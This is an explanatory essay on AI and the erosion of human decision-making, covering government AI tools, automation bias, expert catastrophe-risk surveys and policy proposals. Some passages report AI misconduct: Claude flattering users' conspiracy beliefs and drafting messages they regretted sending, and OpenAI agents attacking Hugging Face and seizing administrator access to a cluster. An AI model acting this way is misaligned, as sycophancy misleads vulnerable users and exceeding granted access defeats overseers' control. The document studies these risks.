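In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his government. He said it would take over decisions on public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. News outlets around the world called Diella the first AI minister.

Diella's actual powers were much smaller. It had started in January as an assistant on the government's website, helping people obtain official documents, and it was still carrying out routine services when it was appointed. The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister" and did not give Diella a minister's legal powers. Rama said that decisions on tenders would gradually pass to Diella, but the government did not explain how people would oversee them.

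Even if Diella did choose the winning bids, people would still write the tender rules, enter the data and maintain the system. If the people who control the system took bribes, it would offer little protection against corruption. In December 2025 Albanian prosecutors were investigating the director and deputy director of the state agency that had developed Diella, on suspicion of rigging tenders.

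### Benefits, contracts and advice to leaders

Less famous systems already have more influence over public money. In January 2026 Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse, so the AI's role is formally advisory. But the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a financial reason to want clinicians to agree when the AI recommends refusal.

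A US effort to cut government contracts shows how weak AI advice can affect real decisions. In 2025 an engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting team, used AI to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and sometimes generated false values, listing contracts worth about $35,000 as worth $34 million. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning that the department could do without them. The tool did not cancel contracts itself, but it determined which ones officials had to defend. Officials were supposed to review the list, and ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) found that at least two dozen of the contracts on it had already been cancelled.

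The Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic to calculate debts and sent out claims with little human checking. How much a public body delegates to software therefore depends little on how advanced the software is.

Some politicians also consult chatbots themselves. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used them for a second opinion. *Who's in Charge?* notes that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use them to help write speeches. Both uses count as advice, and outsiders can rarely tell how much that advice changes. A chatbot may improve a prime minister's decision if he asks it for objections to a policy he has already chosen, but it may effectively make the decision for him if he asks which policy to choose and has no time to consider others.

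### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the November 2026 American midterm elections used AI to make advertisements and spent $187 million promoting them, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). That ratio implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 in 2024, so it is large mainly because they had barely begun using such advertisements. About 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

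Many uses of AI in political advertisements were mundane, such as replacing stock footage, but one advertisement showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue he never gave. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose the use of AI, as Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

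The campaigns delegated the production of the advertisements, but they still chose their targets and messages and paid to show the results. The figures therefore don't show that AI decided how to run a campaign, or how many votes the advertisements changed. They are relevant to human influence more indirectly, because voters use what they see to decide whom to trust, and a fabricated speech can mislead them even if a person made every choice behind it.

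### Personal decisions and chatbots

Researchers have tried to measure a loss of human judgment directly in only one area, private conversations. *Who's in Charge?*, by two Anthropic researchers and two of the people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025.

It looked for conversations in which a chatbot might disempower someone by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgment, or taking over actions that ought to reflect their values. Asking for help with a spreadsheet would not count, but repeatedly asking what to text a partner and sending each answer word for word might.

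One AI model filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then graded the rest from "none" to "severe". When people graded a test set, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of theirs. This is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale, since grading a "moderate" case as "severe" would pass.

| What the study counted | Share of all conversations |
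|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to take over actions | About 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it | 0.048% |
| Signs that someone had acted against their own values and regretted it | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

The figure for actions comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Severe potential for AI to replace a person's moral judgment also appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and the study found no case where it had visibly done so.

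The individual cases are more disturbing than the rates. Claude told some users they were right to believe in elaborate plots against them, and some of these users ended relationships or prepared public announcements as a result. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then immediately regretted it and said things such as "it wasn't me". The false beliefs usually came from the users. Claude agreed enthusiastically, and the users built on its answers.

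About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user in one of the three ways, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The overall rate was low partly because software accounted for roughly 40% of all Claude use.

Low rates can still affect many people. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. If the risk were the same every time, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have about a 53% chance of at least one severe case (1 − 0.99924¹⁰⁰⁰). But the risk surely varies, and a small number of vulnerable users may account for most cases. The study counted conversations and could not follow individuals, so it cannot show whether the effect is small on many people or large on a few.

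People may not correct the problem themselves, since users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment. Among conversations that received feedback, the share with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people leaving feedback may have changed. If people like answers that weaken their judgment, a company that trains its chatbot on their approval could make the problem worse. But some users may be glad to have help with a difficult decision, which need not be harmful.

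### Does a person's approval mean anything?

All of these measures are weak for the middle category, where AI acts after a person approves. They may record the approval, but they seldom record whether that person could have noticed a mistake or felt free to say no.

Having an automated aid can make people more likely to miss problems that the aid fails to flag. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked people to monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that usually alerted them to important events but sometimes failed to. When the aid missed an event, people who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without one.

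Expertise helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
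| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestion was correct, all three groups did about equally well. A hospital that looked only at those cases would see no benefit from experience and might conclude that junior staff were enough.

People do not always trust a machine more than another person. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful. The experiment compared two sources of advice, so it does not show that the civil servants could spot a bad prediction from either one.

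It is hard to tell from the share of recommendations people approve whether they have handed the decision to AI. Suppose a benefits system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. One caseworker reads every file and rejects those 20. Another rejects 20 at random to look diligent, and would catch fewer than one mistake on average. Both approve 98% of the recommendations, and both would count as human oversight in a survey.

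An agency could tell them apart by adding some recommendations it knew to be wrong and counting how many each caseworker caught. It would have to withdraw any that were missed before they affected anyone. Airports already test security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage.

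## How far do experts disagree, and why?

Experts' published estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from almost 0% to almost 100%. Much of that disagreement is real, but experts have also often answered different questions. Some surveys covered human extinction or mass death, others covered a loss of human influence that might not kill anyone, and the best-known survey combined the two.

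### Surveys about extinction and mass death

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 15% of those it contacted took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", each put to a different group.

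| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |

The second median should not be higher than the first, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment. Naming a particular cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

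The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the survey is better evidence that worry was not confined to a fringe. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, put the chance at 10% or more. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

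Sceptics may have been less willing to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organiser argues that people underestimate how robust its methods are because of misunderstandings. A 15% response rate is normal for a survey this large, but nobody knows how the other 85% of those invited would have answered.

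In a survey of 475 people published in 2025 by the AAAI's panel on the future of AI research, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general AI. Critics of takeover scenarios often cite this figure, but the question was about one route to general AI, not about danger. Someone could doubt that larger language models will produce general AI and still expect a new method to do so.

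The most detailed survey of 2026 comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questions regularly. The panel began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June, the institute asked them how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

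| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one happened.

Almost everyone on the panel thought smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, who usually give lower estimates of extinction risk than AI experts do, said 70%. The public said 35%.

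### Surveys about loss of influence

Fewer surveys ask about influence separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks one by one. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey. Other participants volunteered or came through professional networks.

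The table gives their average estimates of the chance that a risk leads to catastrophe within five years.

| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | About 22% | 12% |
| Power concentration and unfair sharing of benefits | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | About 17% | 9% |

These numbers look much more alarming than the Forecasting Research Institute's, partly because the threshold is much lower. A catastrophe here could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy, whereas the institute's question required more than 800 million deaths.

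The experts were about as worried about people using AI to gather power as about AI acting against people. Power concentration was also among the risks they most often chose as a top-three concern, at 23.5%.

In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the risk closest to gradual disempowerment was "loss of human agency and autonomy", defined partly as delegating key decisions to AI. Experts did not rate it among the five most severe risks, and they put its chance of causing a catastrophe at between 5% and 10% with safeguards in place. But a five-year horizon is short for a gradual process, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find a security disaster easier to picture than a slow social change.

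The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts whether more of the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian. Two of them, China and Russia, already count as authoritarian on a widely used index. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This forecast concerns human rulers, who might use AI for surveillance and censorship. The same panel gave a much lower chance, 5%, of mass death by 2050.

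Experts were more hopeful about personal judgment. In an earlier round, from April and May 2026, 58% of them expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Among the public, 37% agreed and 39% expected people to get worse. The experts may know more about what AI will be able to do, but that doesn't obviously help them predict whether people will keep thinking for themselves.

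### What the International AI Safety Report concluded

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to a shared expert judgment on loss of control. It found early signs of some of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would let AI escape human control, and called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous", as Veiga reported.

That judgment came before the incidents of summer 2026. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, AI systems would have to become much better at planning alone over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents in the summer incidents did some of these things, but testers could still stop them. The incidents add to the early signs the report described but don't overturn its conclusion.

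Both rounds of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also closed before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face in July. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The incidents might explain some of the difference, but so might the wording of the questions or who was asked.

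### Personal estimates of "doom"

People in the field often state their own probability of an AI catastrophe, which they call p(doom). Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, has put his at 99.99%. Elon Musk has said about 20%, and Dario Amodei has said 10% to 25%. LeCun considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

These estimates are hard to compare because "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, and many people give no date. A person's estimate can also change. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%, while Axios reports a more recent estimate of 10% to 20%. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

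The estimates that drew the most attention in September 2026 were more specific. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated at least a 10% chance of human extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

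Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, described a different outcome. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His statement bears more directly on who makes decisions, but it is harder to check later because he gave no number or date.

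A personal estimate is useful mainly when the person who made it explains how they reached it, as Carlsmith did with his six premises. Readers can then replace the steps they doubt, rather than having to accept or reject a bare figure such as 10%.

### A controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for beliefs that tend to go together. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a major machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded.

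The experts' answers formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. The other group sees advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Because the groups differ on whether AI will have goals, an argument about how to contain a system with bad goals may seem pointless to the first group and urgent to the second.

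People in the first cluster also knew less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with almost any goal, or had heard only the name. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always switch AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

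Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research, but the evidence is fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). It is also unclear which causes which, because people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The safety researchers in the sample knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could equally say that safety researchers worry because they know less about how AI works.

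In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, about 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. So each side can cite a survey that seems to show that the other is uninformed.

Field also tested whether reading would change people's minds by randomly assigning them one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether deeper knowledge would change people's views.

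The two camps are closer than their labels suggest. In the same survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, seeing the risks as overstated but still worth working on.

### What happened when the two sides argued for eight weeks

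The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer test in April and May 2023 and published it in 2024. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

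Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the debate | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after the debate | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance that AI exceeds people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
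| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force deciding the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The debate barely changed either group's views, and many participants said its arguments were not the reason for the small changes that did occur. Each side could summarise the other's case accurately, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for why their views changed so little.

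The groups expected very capable AI to arrive this century, but they disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These questions are close to the later premises of Carlsmith's argument, on which the superforecasters who assessed it also disagreed with him.

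The last row of the table is the most relevant to losing control of decisions. The median sceptic did expect AI to displace people as the main force in the world, but more than 400 years later than the worried group's median. On the sceptics' timetable, governments would have many generations to decide how much authority to give up, whereas on the worried group's, the displacement might happen while politicians now in their forties are still in office.

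Participants also looked for events that would change their minds by 2030. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown on its own. Yet the institute calculated that learning whether AI could do this would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world before they revised their estimates, while the worried participants cared more about progress in alignment research. New evidence might therefore persuade only one of the groups.

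Different assumptions about how to predict unprecedented events underlay these questions. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after people arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps. One reader, commenting on the institute's summary, objected that such an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people chosen for their record of accurate prediction. That objection has some force, but it depends on how accurate those people's predictions about AI have been.

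The groups were small, and the institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so their medians do not represent experts in general. The study is much better evidence that long, careful discussion may not produce agreement.

### Who gains from alarm, and who gains from calm

Many people explain the disagreement by motive. In 2023 LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of using fear of AI to lobby for rules that would let a few companies control the industry. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that alarm can work as "a kind of salesmanship", because a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. Such alarm may also draw attention away from fraud, deepfakes and other harms that already exist.

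Ball thinks some of those who have sounded the alarm, including Coxon and Hubinger, were sincere, but he complains that journalists never asked how Hubinger had arrived at his number. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate by presenting its leaders as geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand.

Sceptics have commercial interests too. When LeCun made his accusation, he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which released its models openly and stood to lose from strict controls. He now runs AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models and has more to offer investors if language models are a dead end. Every AI company also has reason to sound reassuring, because frightened governments may restrict its products. Axios notes that shareholders and investors press these companies to build quickly.

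Some people who warn of the danger have acted against their own financial interest. Coxon gave up his job, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. But people can have other motives. Safety researchers gain funding, status and a sense of purpose if their subject is the most important in the world, and academics may gain attention by dismissing the danger.

Each camp has some interests that favour its view and some that go against it, so interests cannot show which camp is right. They matter most when a claim has to be taken on trust. Hubinger's 10% and LeCun's lack of concern are both personal judgments, so it is reasonable to ask what each man stands to gain. Interests matter much less when other people can check the claim. The records of the Hugging Face break-in would show the same behaviour whoever profited from the news, and an objection to Carlsmith's fourth premise is equally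 good whether or not the person making it owns shares in an AI company.

### Who predicted AI's progress best

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Benjamin Todd, who had also made forecasts, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who treated their predictions for the next six months as predictions for the next six to 18 months would have done well.

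| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
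| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | A Millennium Prize problem solved in September 2026, by Todd's account |

Todd expected more progress than most forecasters on both tests, so the typical forecast was further off than his. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group whose median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly right. Three quarters of that group gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from AI.

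Superforecasters have predicted elections and wars well, but not the speed of AI progress, so their very low estimates of the risk of catastrophe deserve less weight than they seemed to in 2023.

It does not follow that the high estimates are right. Suppose someone accepts the Forecasting Research Institute's medians for 2100, which are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and ignores everything in between. If she thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, her overall estimate is 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). If the results of 2026 make her certain that progress will be rapid, her estimate more than doubles to 10%, but that is still half the worried group's estimate after eight weeks of debate.

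Her estimate, like Carlsmith's, would be much higher only if she also changed her mind about AI systems' goals or how people would respond. The worried and sceptical groups of 2023 already agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most mental work by 2100, but their estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of more than 150.

Todd also reviewed forecasts about AI's effects on society. He and most other forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this combination of rapid technical progress and slow economic change. But the early years of gradual disempowerment could look the same, since companies and ministries might start to rely on AI long before they needed fewer people.

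## Which policies does each side favour, and where do they agree?

People who expect a takeover mostly want limits on building AI, because they think nobody could contain a sufficiently capable misaligned system once it existed. In March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems, according to *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a critical review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI.

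A company that pauses alone may lose its lead, the dilemma the fictional committee faces in *AI 2027*. A lasting pause would therefore need an agreement among rivals, including rival countries, and a way for each to check on the others. Such checks are conceivable because a cluster for training a frontier model may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner thinks that features built into chips might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement, though engineers would have to develop them first.

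A pause on new models would do much less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because an insurer, for example, could still replace its claims staff with the models it already had.

### Taxes, ownership and reserved decisions

Researchers who fear gradual disempowerment look for ways to protect people's incomes and influence. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI companies count to bill for the use of their models, and the tax would add a percentage to the bill. If someone in Greece spends €20 a month on a chatbot and the rate is 10%, the AI company would pay the Greek treasury €2 a month, even if the model runs in another country. A tax on profits is easier to avoid, because the company can record its profits wherever taxes are low.

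Governments could tax computation instead, but engineers keep finding ways to do the same work with less of it. If a company halved the computation needed to write 1,000 tokens, it would owe half as much tax, even though its model replaced just as much human work.

Because AI companies might under-report their tokens, Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud computing providers keep a separate count. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. The first two methods still have unsolved technical problems, so for now only the most intrusive one would work. A firm that ran a freely available model on its own computers could escape the tax altogether unless governments tracked advanced chips. Small countries that adopted the tax might also face retaliation, since the United States has threatened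 tariffs against countries that tax digital services.

A bigger weakness is that the tax would apply only to final consumers. Irwin and colleagues exempt business use to avoid discouraging investment, so the insurer would pay nothing extra when it replaced its claims staff. The tax would raise money but do little to slow the replacement of workers, and a government funded by token taxes would need its workers no more than one funded by oil. Supporters want the tax in place early, while governments still have reasons to look after their citizens.

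Irwin and colleagues also mention national AI wealth funds and AI run as a public utility. A fund like Norway's could pay people an income that does not depend on their work, but it would give them influence only if they could vote out the politicians who controlled it.

Other proposals reserve certain decisions for people. Legislators cannot foresee every choice that goes into a government AI system, so the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that the US executive should need Congress's approval to deploy AI in certain high-risk settings. A president who wanted to replace soldiers with obedient machines would have to win a vote first. This would be a real obstacle to the kind of coup that Davidson and his co-authors describe, as long as the president still obeyed the law. It would do less to ensure that people checked the system's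 individual decisions once it was deployed, and legislators who did not understand a system might approve it without proper scrutiny.

### The case for resilience

Those who see AI as a normal technology prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb harm and recover. They contrast it with nonproliferation, the attempt to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan made this case in May 2026 in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* They were answering Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of AI's slow effect on jobs but thought that the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons could justify extraordinary regulation. He had not defined the term, so they offered three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

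- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. An emergency order against publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have all three. Some of the measures they recommend have two. For example, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which is precautionary and burdens laboratories that have done nothing wrong. This doesn't contradict their argument, but it shows that policies meant to build resilience can also restrict people.

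Kapoor and Narayanan argue against nonproliferation by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons. Enforcing the nuclear rules has taken decades of diplomacy and inspections, and at times military confrontation. This was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since its core techniques are widely known and competitors can match the best models within months. To keep a dangerous ability from spreading, a government would have to license new models, then restrict open-weight ones, then perhaps control who could use the rest. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such rules to say where they would stop.

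They do not object to every restriction. They regard American export controls on chips as a modest measure, and think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They worry that a government relying mainly on restrictions would have nothing to fall back on if a technical breakthrough suddenly made powerful models cheap to train.

Their position has some historical support. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some, fearing that criminals would use it to hide. Courts and later administrations loosened the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Security researchers have also long had free programs that find far more software flaws than a person could by hand. Attackers could use these programs too, but defenders gained more because they had fuller access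 to their own systems. Even so, teenagers managed to bring down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet.

For AI, resilience would mean helping hospitals, schools and power companies to test their own systems, and paying people who report flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour this policy, admit that it depends on cooperation among many public bodies and that the US government is bad at this. A president can restrict a few companies with one order, but nobody can order every hospital to have good security.

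### When resilience comes too late

Toner also rejects indefinite nonproliferation, but she is more worried about running out of time. She calls the period between the first model with a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". The best models keep getting more expensive to build, but any given level of ability gets cheaper to match. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop in a couple of years.

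Toner supports a limited kind of nonproliferation, such as a temporary delay in releasing open-weight models that could help attackers. Suppose a country's hospitals need 18 months to replace vulnerable software, but open-weight models will be able to exploit it in six. Delaying the release of those models by 12 months would give the hospitals enough time to replace the software first, but only if they used the delay to do so.

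Adaptation works for harms that people can repair, such as the loss of hospital files that have a backup. It cannot bring back people killed by an engineered virus, and a company cannot take back every copy of a model it has published. Some weapons may also have no good defence. Toner concedes that if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive together, adaptation may not prevent a catastrophe.

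She also excludes takeover from her argument, because people have long experience of adapting to new weapons but none of living with machines more capable than themselves. The May essay is also mainly about people misusing AI. Both are good arguments against trying to keep a known ability secret forever, but neither settles whether a company should build a system it might not be able to control. Hugging Face had no adaptation buffer, because the attack on it came from inside a developer's own tests.

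### The joint statement of November 2025

*AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" agree on more than their readers might expect. At a workshop in July 2025, some members of the two teams spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a statement that Kapoor, Narayanan and three members of the *AI 2027* team revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

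Both sides expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology before "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view would have failed if strong AGI arrived within a decade, but they do not expect this because they think such a system could develop only through long experience in the real world. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival.

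| Shared forecast | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028, AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, possibly even ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one |
| At the end of 2029, AI might still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | The best models still made mistakes on easy questions when they had to be right every time |
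| Until strong AGI arrives, AI will not work autonomously for long periods | OpenAI's agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days |
| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs | Studies found no large fall in total employment |
| In early 2029, AI will not be able to discover new science independently | In November 2026 Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance, and the Lean community certified the proof |

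The last forecast has held up worst, and for mathematics it was wrong within about a year. A strict reader could say that a guided discovery is not independent, but it is very unlikely that the forecasters had a result of that size in mind.

It may last longer for research that requires someone to choose the question and judge messy results. In August 2026 Narayanan's team reported that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, though *At a glance*, a list of the team's work, describes this as early evidence from two case studies. The forecast about long autonomous work also now looks inaccurate. This matters for policy because an agent that works for days without supervision can do a lot of damage before anyone checks.

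The six also agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They based several policies on this.

**Critical decisions.** Both sides say current AI systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. The *AI 2027* side might allow this later, after rigorous proof that a system was safe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, which is close to the control of data centres that both sides had warned against.

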